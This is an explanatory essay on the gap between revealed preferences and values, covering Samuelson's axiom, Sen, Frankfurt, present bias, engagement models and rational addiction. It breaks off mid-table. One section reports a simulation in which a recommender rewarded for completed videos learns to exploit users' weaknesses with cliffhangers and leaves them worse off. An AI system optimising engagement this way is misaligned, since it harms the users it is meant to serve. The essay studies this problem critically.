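# When what people choose differs from what they value: clickbait, compulsive internet use, obesity and institutional decline

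## What is a revealed preference, and how does it differ from a person's values?

A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from what they chose when something else was available. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in economics in 1938, and it now guides decisions far outside that field. Supermarkets rely on it when they give more shelf space to whatever sells, and social media companies rely on it when they show people more of what they click on. Politicians rely on it loosely when they say that an election result shows what the people want.

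A person's values are the standards by which they judge their choices and their life, as distinct from what they want at a given moment. Someone can buy cigarettes every morning even though smoking is the habit they would most like to quit. The gap between choices and values hardly matters for much of what people buy, since few shoppers have a considered view on apples versus pears. It matters when a company or government infers from people's choices what is good for them, then gives them more of what they chose.

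### Samuelson's consistency condition

Economists once used utility, the satisfaction a good gives, to explain what people buy. Because nobody could observe utility, later economists asked only at what rate a person would trade one good for another and feel no worse off. Samuelson argued in a 1938 paper, in a passage reproduced in *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011), that introspection gives no better access to those rates than to utility itself. He proposed starting with purchases, which anyone can record, and requiring only that they be consistent.

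Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears. In the first week apples cost £2 a kilo and pears £1, and she buys three kilos of apples and one of pears for £7. She could have bought one kilo of apples and three of pears for £5. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys one kilo of apples and three of pears, again for £7, although her old basket would have cost only £5. Each week she chose one basket when she could have afforded the other. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no stable ranking of the baskets can explain both purchases.

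Different prices in the second week would remove the inconsistency. If apples had gone up to £4 while pears stayed at £1, the apple basket would have cost £13. A shopper with only £7 could then have bought the pear basket without breaking any rule, because she could not have afforded the apple basket.

Economists call the rule the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person buys basket *x* at prices *p* and a different basket *y* at prices *q*, and *y* was affordable the first time (*p·y* ≤ *p·x*, where *p·x* is the cost of *x* at prices *p*), then *x* must have been too expensive the second time (*q·x* > *q·y*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version without prices: if someone chooses X from a menu that includes Y, they must never choose Y and not X from another menu that includes both.

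People can break this rule, so it makes a testable claim, but breaking it need not be foolish. The encyclopedia gives the example of a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. The visitor preferred tea to going home the first time but not the second, because the offer of cocaine changed what the visitor knew about the friend. The rule is also hard to test on everyday behaviour. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen observed that people like variety and that their tastes change over time. An apparent inconsistency may therefore be neither a mistake nor evidence against the rule, since the shopper may just have stopped liking apples.

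### From predicting choices to judging welfare

The rule doesn't imply that the apples were good for her. Samuelson warned that nothing in his 1938 paper "touches upon at any point the problem of welfare economics", except by exposing a confusion in the older theory (quoted in Joe Edelman, *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, 2021). Welfare economics judges whether people are better or worse off.

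Later economists used the idea that way anyway. Silva-Leander explains that they did so through the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu formalised in 1954. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches a point where no change could benefit one person without harming another. To apply it, economists need a measure of benefit, and they get one from revealed preference by inferring people's preferences from their purchases, and what gives them utility from their preferences. The claim that market prices are the right weights for adding up national income relies on the same inferences. If either inference fails, prices become a poor guide to how well people are doing.

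Inferring what people value from what they choose is now routine. In the textbook chapter *Rationality preferences and utility theory*, people choose according to a ranking of options, and welfare economics tries to help them get options higher in that same ranking. *Understanding Online Choices, Preferences, and Welfare* (2024), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, says that much policy appraisal by Ofcom, other regulators and government departments is based on inferring value from observed choices.

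Whether we can infer that people benefit from what they choose depends partly on what a preference is, and economists and philosophers disagree about that. Neither of the two views described here makes the inference easy. On the behaviourist view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to many economists, a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices. Nobody can then choose against their preferences, and saying that people got what they preferred means only that they got what they chose. On the mentalist view, a preference is a state of mind, and choices are evidence of it that can mislead an observer. For example, a student choosing a degree acts on beliefs about where it will lead, and a student with false beliefs may pick the degree that serves their wishes worst.

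Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* is the best-known attack on treating what people choose and what they value as the same thing. An economist who sees you choose *x* over *y* says you have "revealed" a preference for *x*, then defines your utility as a number representing that preference. Under these definitions, Sen wrote, a consistent person will appear to maximise their own utility whether they are a single-minded egoist or "a raving altruist". The same ranking has to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what they ought to do and actual behaviour. Sen asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" and replied that a person with no use for the distinctions between them "must be a bit of a fool".

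In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a guest is offered the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and she takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. An observer who saw only the refusal would conclude that she does not want apples, when in fact she refused out of politeness. Sen used the term "commitment" for a stronger version of this, in which a person does what they think is right while expecting to end up worse off than they could have been. He conceded that commitment probably matters little in most private shopping, but he thought it mattered a good deal more for work and public goods, and he suspected that it played a part in voting.

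### Why choice data are hard to give up

Revealed preference has survived despite all this, and Edelman, who wants to replace it, describes strengths that help explain why. Choices reflect in fine detail how each person wants to live, because people make them with knowledge of their own situation. They also record real trade-offs, since paying for something means going without something else, while praising it does not. People make choices in almost every domain of life, and a single choice can reflect morality, prudence and whim together. People who are not introspective or eloquent can still make choices, and purchase histories and voting records let others check them.

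There is also a political argument for treating people's choices as the measure of what they value. If people know best how to run their own lives, an expert who overrules their choices in the name of their "true" values looks like a paternalist. Edelman agrees that people know best, but argues that their choices are not conclusive evidence of what they know. This answer is useful only if there is another source of evidence about what people value.

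A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, for example in a survey. Ofcom gives the example of wanting to spend no more than three hours a day online, though that person's screen time records might show that they spend longer. Economists have usually trusted records of behaviour over survey answers, because respondents can name the brand they would like to be seen buying, whereas sales figures show what they paid for. But Ofcom also points out that some choices mean very little, such as clicking any option on a screen just to get past it. It thinks stated preferences may sometimes be the better guide where a platform controls how options appear and in what order.

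Choices and survey answers can both fail to show a person's reflective preference, which is what they would endorse after thinking it over with adequate information and without immediate temptation or pressure. Reflective preferences are harder to observe because they are hypothetical, and people may not know their own until they have done the thinking. A reflective preference isn't always for abstinence. A smoker who has read the medical evidence and thought about it at leisure may decide that the pleasure is worth the risk, in which case her cigarette purchases match her reflective preference.

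### Wanting not to want something

Many smokers are in a different position, and in 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced terms that help describe it. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as the wish not to want cigarettes. Frankfurt emphasized second-order volitions, which are wishes about which desire should move one to act. To illustrate the difference, he described a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it better, but doesn't want to act on it.

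Frankfurt's cases of drug addiction also apply to tobacco. Three people might each buy a packet of cigarettes a day. One hates the craving and wants to be free of it, another is delighted to be a smoker, and the third has never thought about it. Their purchases look the same in the shop's records, so a health ministry with only the sales figures could not tell whether making cigarettes harder to buy would serve a smoker's wishes or go against them.

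Frankfurt's scheme does not settle which desire a person should act on. A man brought up to be ashamed of a harmless pleasure may wish he did not want it, and might be freer if he ignored that wish. People can also have wishes about their second-order wishes, so it is unclear why the second order should be decisive. This is a reason to ask what a person would endorse on reflection, with good information and away from pressure, before treating any higher-order wish as an expression of their values.

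Sen's *Rational Fools* describes a similar structure in economics. A person can rank the actions open to them by their own welfare, by narrow self-interest, or by what morality requires, and there is also the ranking that their actual choices follow. They can then rank these rankings. In later work, which Silva-Leander quotes, Sen called the results "metarankings", reflecting what a person "would like his preference to be". Examples in *Rational Fools* include wishing to like vegetarian food more and wishing to enjoy smoking less. Observed choices could reveal at most the ranking that a person acts on. Learning about the others requires asking people, so Sen wanted economics to admit introspection and discussion as evidence.

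Silva-Leander shows formally that when a person may act either from self-centred motives or from reasoned principle, each observed choice fits several combinations of underlying preferences. We cannot tell which combination is right from the choice itself, or from more data of the same kind.

### Clicks, purchases and votes

Institutions mostly work with totals of many people's choices. In an earlier draft from the same year, Edelman (2021) describes clicks, views, purchases and votes as summed revealed preferences, and calls the totals "engagement metrics". That stretches the term, which normally means measured user behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent, but the comparison is fair because in each case an institution offers a set of options, counts what people pick and treats the most popular one as the one that serves them best.

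Adding up choices discards the reasons for them. A headline's click count includes both readers who were glad they clicked and readers who felt cheated afterwards. Car sales include purchases by people who would rather not own a car but cannot get to work without one. Edelman lists this last case among several ways a seller can win people's choices without serving their interests, along with misinforming them and creating a situation in which everyone has to keep up with the neighbours. In some of these cases, the person knows that the choice does not express what they want.

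In the conclusion of the August 2021 draft, Edelman attributes clickbait, internet addiction, populist politics, obesity and "various forms of institutional rot" to a single "misalignment between preferences and values". The draft does not define institutional rot, but an earlier passage on science suggests what it means. There, Edelman says that intellectual humility and the pursuit of truth keep science going, while much of what scientists do merely to win tenure or collect citations is clutter.

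Edelman makes this claim in one sentence and offers no data for it. It could be right about some of the five problems and wrong about others. For example, a voter may back a populist because they agree with the programme, and that vote expresses their values even if other people strongly disapprove. Even if all five problems do involve a conflict between choices and values, they may not share a cause. A craving, a misleading headline and a badly chosen performance target may have little in common except that people regret the result. The claim is a hypothesis that needs to be tested separately against the evidence on clickbait, internet use, voting, food and institutions.

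## Why do people choose what they would not endorse?

Someone who regrets a choice may have given in to temptation, acted without thinking, gone along with everyone else, lacked a better option or believed something false. Economists and computer scientists have built separate models of these causes. A correction that works on one cause can do nothing about another, or make it worse.

### Present bias

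People give immediate rewards and costs extra weight, a tendency called present bias, so they reverse a plan when the time comes to act. The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin introduce the idea with an example in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). In February, almost anyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April arrives, most people are inclined to put the work off.

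Economists usually describe present bias with a formula that goes back to a 1968 paper by Phelps and Pollak:

*U* = *u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + …)

*U* is how good a course of action looks today. The enjoyment or suffering it would bring is *u*₀ today, *u*₁ one period later, *u*₂ the period after that, and so on. Delta (*δ*) stands for ordinary impatience, which reduces the weight of an experience a little more with each period of delay. Beta (*β*) reduces the weight of everything later than today by the same proportion. The mere passing of time can reverse a plan if *β* is below 1, but not if *β* is 1.

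For example, a snack might give a person 6 units of pleasure when she eats it and 10 units of harm later. Her *β* is 0.5 and her *δ* is 1. The day before, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so she values the snack at 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2 and decides against it. When the snack is in front of her, only the harm is in the future, so she values it at 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1 and eats it, although she has learned nothing new about it.

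A *β* of 0.5 simplifies the arithmetic but overstates the usual bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, which pools 86 studies, estimates *β* at about 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. At 0.75 the snacker would keep to her plan, since 6 − 0.75 × 10 is negative. She would break it only for snacks with a later cost between 6 and 8. Present bias of ordinary strength therefore reverses only close decisions, so large harms require either many such decisions or another cause.

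Small biases can add up when people mispredict their own future behaviour. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person naive if she expects to have no self-control problems in the future, and sophisticated if she correctly predicts the ones she will have. A naive person can put off an unpleasant task day after day, each time expecting to do it tomorrow. A sophisticated person foresees the consequences of delay and is less likely to procrastinate.

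With pleasures, however, foresight can make people give in sooner. Suppose a bottle of wine would give its owner 10 units of pleasure this year, 16 next year and 30 the year after, and her *β* is 0.5, so she counts future pleasures at half their value. If she is naive, she expects to wait for the 30. That is worth 15 to her now, which is more than 10, so she leaves the bottle alone. Next year she compares 16 with 15 and opens it. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she would open it next year, so she compares 10 with half of 16 and opens it now. In either case, if asked beforehand, she would have chosen to wait the full two years.

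Sophisticated people have a reason to use commitment devices to restrict their own future choices. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs, savings schemes that keep money out of reach until December. Demand for these devices is good evidence that some people foresee their own lapses. Low demand is weaker evidence that people have no self-control problem, because a naive person would see no point in signing up.

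The model does not determine whether the planner's or the eater's wishes should count. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that comparing welfare is difficult when a person disagrees with herself over time. They favour a "long-run perspective", meaning what she would now want her future behaviour to be if she were fully informed. That is close to a reflective preference, but favouring it is their own judgement and does not follow from the formula.

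### Automatic choices: chips and salad

Present bias involves a decision, even if the person later regrets it. People also keep eating or scrolling without deciding to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host sees the empty bowl, concludes that the guest wants more and refills it, but the guest might have been hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

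In their model the host is an online platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. Any harm therefore comes from misreading behaviour, with no need for greed. A user sees one item after another, and two systems govern what she does. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's actual ones. Four quantities determine what happens:

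- *v*, the value, is what an average item is worth to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W*, the outside option, is what the user could have gained in the same time by doing something else.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- *p*, the moreishness, is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user moves to the next item without considering whether to leave.

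A visit has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. She gets nothing from them and loses *W* on each. Adding the phases together gives

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

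utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it stays away if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, and the platform makes its content more moreish without making it any better.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items wanted | Items consumed | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
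| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As *p* rises from 0 to 0.75, sessions grow from two items to five and utility falls from 4 to 1. At 0.8, sessions reach their maximum length, and the user is no better off than if she had never opened the app. At 0.9, a visit would last 11 items and leave her with a utility of −5, so she quits. The platform sees engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why people who publicly delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users, though they cite common experience rather than data for that observation.

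Engagement can also rise because the user really wants to see more. If *p* stays at 0 and the span rises from 0.5 to 0.8, sessions again reach five items, but utility is now 10. A platform that looks only at session length cannot distinguish this user from the one who consumed five items and gained 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. The second condition can fail without any compulsion. For example, a series of instructional videos may keep someone watching for an hour when one short video would have answered their question. On a poster about the model, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the most-viewed calculus tutorial may well be the best one, whereas clickbait can get many views but have little value.

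A platform should not try to remove every temptation either, because moreish content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* = 3 + 2*p*, with the other numbers as before. Utility then rises from 4 at *p* = 0 to 5 at *p* = 0.5, and falls to zero at about 0.88. In this case, the user is best off with some content that keeps her a little longer than she meant to stay.

A platform needs other evidence to find out which situation it is in. It can ask users how much they had wanted to watch. If they wanted two items and watched five, the three unwanted items imply a *p* of 0.75. It can also count visitors, since longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest that its content is like chips. Or it can suggest a break, which gives users who were merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who still want more will carry on. Autoplay has the opposite effect because it removes a moment when system 2 might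 take over.

The number of options on the screen also affects which system chooses. In an extension of the model, the user picks the next item from a list, and any thumbnail may hook system 1. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five will is 67%. A longer list gives system 2 better options, but system 2 makes the choice less often.

These results are theoretical and rest on generous assumptions about the user. The model assumes she correctly predicts how much she will get out of a visit, which is why she quits at the right time. Someone who underestimated how long she would stay could keep coming back even though the visits left her worse off. The model also assumes that past use doesn't affect what she wants later, so it covers moreishness but not habit or addiction.

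### The cost of steering an algorithm

A user who dislikes her feed could try to retrain it by skipping what she doesn't value. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the chips model to examine how much this would demand of her. In this version, system 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, and system 1 then determines how long she stays.

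One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose the singer's music keeps her listening for ten songs on average and calm music for four. An app that maximises listening time will then recommend the singer unless she accepts fewer than 40% of those recommendations. Each refusal means giving up music she likes. If enough other listeners prefer the singer, occasional refusals will not change the app's default, and she has to refuse every time.

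Whether that is worth doing depends on how far ahead she looks. If calm music is worth *r*_b to her and the singer's music *r*_a, she gains from refusing only if her planning horizon is longer than

*r*_b / (*r*_b − *r*_a)

recommendations. With values of 10 and 8, she has to look more than five recommendations ahead. With values of 10 and 9, it is more than ten. A less patient user accepts whatever the app offers, and the app goes on treating her as a fan of the singer.

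Shirali then adds a button whose only benefit to the user is to signal that she does not want this kind of content. If pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.2, the horizon in the example with values of 10 and 8 falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps because she no longer has to express her wishes only through what she consumes. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that charges by use, when an engineer wants a quick answer but the default suits students who prefer long conversations. Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm understands their strategies, so the real burden may well be heavier.

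### Collective traps

People can end up with an outcome they dislike even when everyone has perfect self-control. Suppose each pupil in a school class is either on a social media app or off it. The numbers show how well off a pupil is in each case.

| | All the others are off | All the others are on |
|---|---|---|
| She is off | 10 | 2 |
| She is on | 11 | 6 |

If a pupil's classmates are on the app, she gets a payoff of 6 by joining and 2 by staying out, so she joins. If they are all off it, she still does slightly better by joining, perhaps because the only pupil with a profile gets extra attention. Every pupil reasons the same way, so they all get 6 when they could have had 10 by staying off. Each has chosen correctly given what the others do, so no pupil could do better by choosing more carefully.

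Ordinary measures of consumer benefit miss this because they hold other people's behaviour fixed. Measured that way, the app is worth 6 − 2 = 4 to each user, and she would want payment to give it up. But she is 10 − 6 = 4 worse off than she would be if nobody in the class had it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call it a product market trap when active users of a product would prefer it not to exist, and they report experimental evidence of such a trap for TikTok and Instagram. The trap depends on the product making life worse for people who go without it. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), they give luxury brands as another example, because not owning them can signal low status.

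In the best-known case, ice hockey players left to themselves invariably skated without helmets but almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret ballots, according to the Taipei Times (2005). Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* quotes a 1969 *Newsweek* report on why players went bareheaded after one of them had suffered a serious head injury. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. The magazine expected helmets to spread only through fear or a mandatory rule.

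A player's choice to play without a helmet shows what he prefers given what his opponents wear, while his vote shows what he prefers for everyone. Someone who had only watched the matches would have concluded that players did not want helmets.

The best way out depends on how well a pupil would do as the only one on the app. If that payoff were 11, an agreement to leave would fail because each pupil would gain by going back, so the class would need an enforced rule. If it were 9, nobody would want to return once everybody had left, so leaving together once would be enough.

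### Missing options and missing information

A choice shows at most which of the available options a person likes best. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford retells an example from Tom Slee's 2006 book *No One Makes You Shop at Wal-Mart*. A walker falls down a well in remote country, and his friend offers to throw him a rope for $1,000,000. The walker agrees, and so "reveals" a preference for paying a fortune to be rescued, though he would rather have had the rope for free or had a better friend.

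Sellers can profit from narrowing people's options in less dramatic ways. Suppose a commuter values travelling by bus at 7, driving at 5 and not getting to work at 0. She takes the bus until the route closes because so many of her neighbours have bought cars, and then she buys one too. Car sales go up and her welfare falls from 7 to 5. Edelman gives the similar example of people who need a social media account to find a job.

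Poverty can have the same effect without any seller intending it. Edelman imagines Janet, who takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com because she sees no other way to feed her children. She says she believes in taking responsibility for her family, and Edelman would judge whether her choice expresses that value by asking how she searched. If she considered many ways of taking responsibility and settled on this one, the choice might express it, but if she looked for any job that paid, she would probably rather have had better options. The test is sensible, but a desperate person may not have time to search widely even if she holds that value.

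False or missing information distorts choices even when the right option exists. Stafford illustrates this with George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Buyers will pay $14,000 for a reliable car and $10,000 for one with hidden defects, and sellers want at least those prices. Buyers cannot tell the cars apart. If they think a car is equally likely to be reliable or defective, they will offer $12,000, and no owner of a reliable car will sell at that price. A buyer who works this out offers $10,000 and gets a defective car. The sales record makes it look as if she preferred that car, even though she wanted a reliable one and would have paid a price that an owner would have accepted.

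Slee's examples are deliberately simple, and critics think he makes markets look worse than they are. Stafford reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok faulted the book for ignoring much of what economists know about how markets get around these problems. For instance, the owner of a reliable car can prove that it's reliable by offering a warranty. So the examples establish that a free choice can fail to show what someone wants, but not how often that happens.

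### When a system learns from choices it has influenced

Unlike the fixed options discussed so far, a recommender system changes what it offers in response to what people do. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which people's behaviour produces data, an algorithm learns from the data and determines what people see, and what they see influences their behaviour.

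A simple ranking can create the preference it appears to measure. Suppose two songs are equally good, but 80% of listeners download whichever is at the top of the chart and the rest download the other. The first download puts one song on top by luck. After 1,000 listeners, that song will have about 800 downloads and the other about 200, and an analyst might conclude that people like it four times as much. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, researchers ranked songs by unknown artists according to earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, different songs won in identical settings, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success.

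Lerman argues that the loop also favours impulsive behaviour, because quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. She blames the loop for political polarisation and poor adolescent mental health, but this is more a research proposal than a finding, and she acknowledges that the causal effect of social media on mental health is still disputed.

In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated how a system could learn to exploit people without anyone intending it. Each day a recommender picked one of 1,000 videos for a simulated user. Some features of a video matched what the user enjoyed, while others were tricks, such as cliffhangers, that could keep the user watching. Both affected the chance that the user would watch to the end, but only the enjoyable features benefited the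 user.

An exploitative recommender, which knew the user's tastes and weaknesses, got about 77% of its videos watched to the end. It left users worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of about −2.4. A second recommender always picked the video the user would enjoy most. Only 46% of its videos were finished, but users scored about +3. A third started with no knowledge and learned from what people finished, and it behaved more and more like the exploitative one. The exact scores depend on payoffs that Gorman and Armstrong chose, but the third recommender became more exploitative because it was rewarded for completed videos.

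More viewing data would not solve the problem. Like the shop's cigarette sales records, the data would look the same whether a viewer loves cliffhangers or cannot resist them. Gorman and Armstrong argue that to tell these cases apart, a designer has to add an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

Recommendations may change users' tastes as well as the system's estimate of those tastes. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which what people watch gradually shifts their opinions, which then influence later recommendations. In the model, users who know this can prevent or limit the shift by consuming less, and still get some benefit from the platform. Such a change is not always harmful. Someone who comes to love opera through a music app may be glad of it, and we can learn whether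 she endorses the taste only from her own later judgement.

One partial remedy is to record what people choose without a recommendation. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models these autonomous choices separately, but lets users choose only among items they already know about. This restriction is realistic, and it means that earlier recommendations can influence even unprompted choices.

### Matching the correction to the cause

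| Cause of the choice | Correction that fits | Correction likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Choosing in advance, a commitment device, or a charge at the moment of choice | Telling people about costs they already know |
| Automatic behaviour | Breaks, no autoplay, ranking that draws on users' later judgements | Ranking by time spent |
| Collective trap | An enforced rule or a coordinated exit | Asking individuals to abstain |
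| Missing options | Restoring or adding an alternative | Advice to choose more wisely |
| Missing information | Labels, inspections, warranties | Limits on how much people may buy |
| Feedback | Random variation in what people see, and evidence other than their behaviour | More data of the same kind |

In the snack example, an immediate charge of 2 changes the value of eating the snack from +1 to −1 in the person's eyes, so she keeps to her plan. She would have welcomed the charge the day before. But the shop has to charge everyone, including customers who have considered the later harm and still think the snack is worth it. A voluntary commitment device avoids charging those customers, but naive people won't use it because they don't expect to need it.

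Individual restraint does the most harm in a collective trap. A pupil who installs a blocker and leaves the app alone goes from 6 to 2. If she removes the blocker a week later, an observer might attribute that to weak will, when she has only noticed that all her friends are still on the app. A ban for the whole class would take her from 6 to 10, but it would only be a loss for pupils who use the app for something they value.

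Several causes can affect the same person. A teenager may join an app because her friends are there, stay up late because each video leads to the next, and see more videos like those the next day because she watched them. Turning off autoplay might let her sleep an hour longer without making it any easier to quit the app. To find out what keeps her on the app, a researcher could ask whether she would pay to limit her use, whether she would quit if her friends did, and whether she would have chosen the same videos from a list the day before.

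## How can a real conflict be told from a preference that others dislike?

A father who thinks his son plays too many video games may say that the boy's choices conflict with the boy's real values, when they conflict only with the father's. To show a real conflict, the father would need evidence that the son himself, at some other time or in some other setting, wants to play less. Some economists think that no evidence of this kind should outweigh what the son does.

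### The case for trusting choices

A government that follows people's choices does not have to decide what a good life is. As Kreitner explains in *Anti-preferences* (2021), a theory that equates welfare with satisfied preferences allows for any idea of the good that a person holds. A theorist's list of good things might include some that the person does not care about.

Addiction looks like the clearest counterexample, but Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions are usually rational. By this they mean that addicts follow a consistent plan that gives them the most utility over their lives. In their model, past use builds up a stock, *S*, that wears off over time:

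change in *S* = *c* − *dS*

Here *c* is current use and *d* is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. With a harmful drug, a larger stock of past use makes the user worse off at any given level of current use, but it also increases what she gains from using more. She foresees both effects and adds the future harm to the shop price to get the full price. She is prone to addiction if past use raises her enjoyment of another cigarette by more than it raises the full price.

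Suppose a woman is planning for two years and cares about both years equally. A year's cigarettes cost her the equivalent of 4 units of enjoyment. They give her 3 units if she did not smoke the year before and 9 if she did, but smoking in the first year also lowers her enjoyment in the second by 6 units, whatever she does then. Normally she would never start. But during a divorce in the first year, cigarettes give her 8 units, so she gains 4. In the second year she gets 9 − 4 − 6 = −1 if she continues and −6 if she stops, so she continues. Her total is 4 − 1 = 3, compared with 0 if she had never smoked.

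In the second year she can honestly say she wishes she were a non-smoker, yet a ban would take her from −1 to −6. Becker and Murphy compare addicts who say they want to stop but cannot with single people who say the same about getting married. In their view, both groups will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently larger than the short-term losses.

Researchers can also look for signs of foresight. If the woman learns during her divorce that the price will be 8 next year, starting would bring her 4 this year and −5 next year, for a total of −1. So she doesn't start, even though today's price hasn't changed. A short-sighted person would consider only the immediate gain of 4 and start anyway.

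Becker and Murphy had evidence that smokers think ahead. In the 11 years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964, cigarette consumption per head fell by 34%. Over the same period, smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third, even though most of the harm to them was decades away. Addicts also seem to respond to prices. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that a 10% price rise reduces cigarette consumption by about 6% in the long run, and a study in which small changes in liquor taxes had a large effect on deaths from cirrhosis.

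Their theory even explains abrupt quitting, which looks like a desperate measure against a weak will. When each cigarette strongly increases the appeal of the next, moderate smoking is unstable and tends to either grow into a heavy habit or stop. A rational smoker who decides to quit a strong addiction therefore stops at once.

### Should economists look behind choices?

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, gave a more general argument for relying on choices. They accepted that psychology can inspire an economic theory, but not that brain scans or reported feelings can test one. They thought a new theory adds nothing unless it predicts different choices from the existing theory, in which case economists can test it by observing what people choose.

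They also objected to judging welfare by anything other than choice. In a passage quoted in the economist Noah Smith's blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (Noahpinion, 2015), they called this "a form of social activism", which amounts to telling people to change their preferences or asking someone in authority to intervene for them. In his slides for a talk, *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, Pesendorfer adds that the economist's notion of welfare is a definition, so evidence cannot disprove it.

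Gul and Pesendorfer's approach can still detect inner conflict if it affects choices. In 1979, David Kreps studied how people choose between menus. An ordinary consumer values a menu by its best item, so adding a worse one makes no difference to her. Someone unsure of what she will want later may prefer a longer menu. A dieter who pays to have the cake taken off the menu fits neither pattern, and an economist can observe the payment without asking how she feels.

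Smith doubted that choices are the only useful evidence. Share prices, for example, cannot show whether investors have become more nervous about risk or have changed their expectations, but surveys of their expectations might. He also argued that every measure of welfare, including those based on choice, involves a moral decision. He is right. Evidence cannot disprove a definition of welfare based on choice, so the definition cannot be used to show that a regretted purchase did the buyer any good. Smith conceded, however, that no psychological measure had gained much acceptance as a replacement for choice.

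### Is talk about values cheap?

A smoker who tells her doctor that she wants to quit loses nothing by saying so and may win approval. Surveys could therefore show widespread conflict between choices and values when people merely want to look good. Bernheim, an American economist, warns that people are tempted to give answers that reflect well on their character. They may even come to believe those answers, so honesty only partly prevents the problem.

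Pilot surveys that he ran with Jim Andreoni suggest that the problem is serious. Very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but such ratings were common when people were asked about the past. In another survey, one group predicted how happy they would feel after a misfortune, and a second group predicted how happy they would say they were in a survey. The second group gave higher numbers, as if they knew that people hide their unhappiness. These findings are preliminary and concern happiness, but people probably have even more room to flatter themselves when asked about their values.

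### Hypocrisy and weakness of will

The evidence on smoking shows that people respond to future costs, but not that they follow a consistent plan, because people with present bias also respond to future costs, though less. In 2001, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found that announced tax rises reduce current smoking, as Becker and Murphy predicted. They also modelled smokers whose plans are inconsistent over time and concluded, in a passage that Pesendorfer quotes, that a benevolent planner would want to intervene. The statistical evidence for rational addiction is also fragile. In 2004, Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst showed that the usual test, when applied to aggregate data, tends to find addiction where there is none, for example to milk.

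There is also direct evidence against consistent planning. Becker and Murphy assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, which rules out present bias, but studies have found this bias, especially for rewards other than money. Their definition of rationality is also weak, as they acknowledge, because it counts even a person who ignores the future entirely as rational. An addiction can therefore be rational in this sense even if the addict would not endorse it on reflection.

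We can test a charge of hypocrisy because hypocrites and weak-willed people behave differently when nobody is watching. The table shows what we should expect from four smokers who all say they would like to stop. The penalty is a sum of money they forfeit if they smoke.

| | Private choice for next week | Would take a painless cure | Would privately sign up for a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypocrite | Smoking | No | No |
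| Rational addict | Smoking | Yes | No |
| Weak-willed and aware of it | Not smoking | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-willed and unaware of it | Not smoking | Yes | No |

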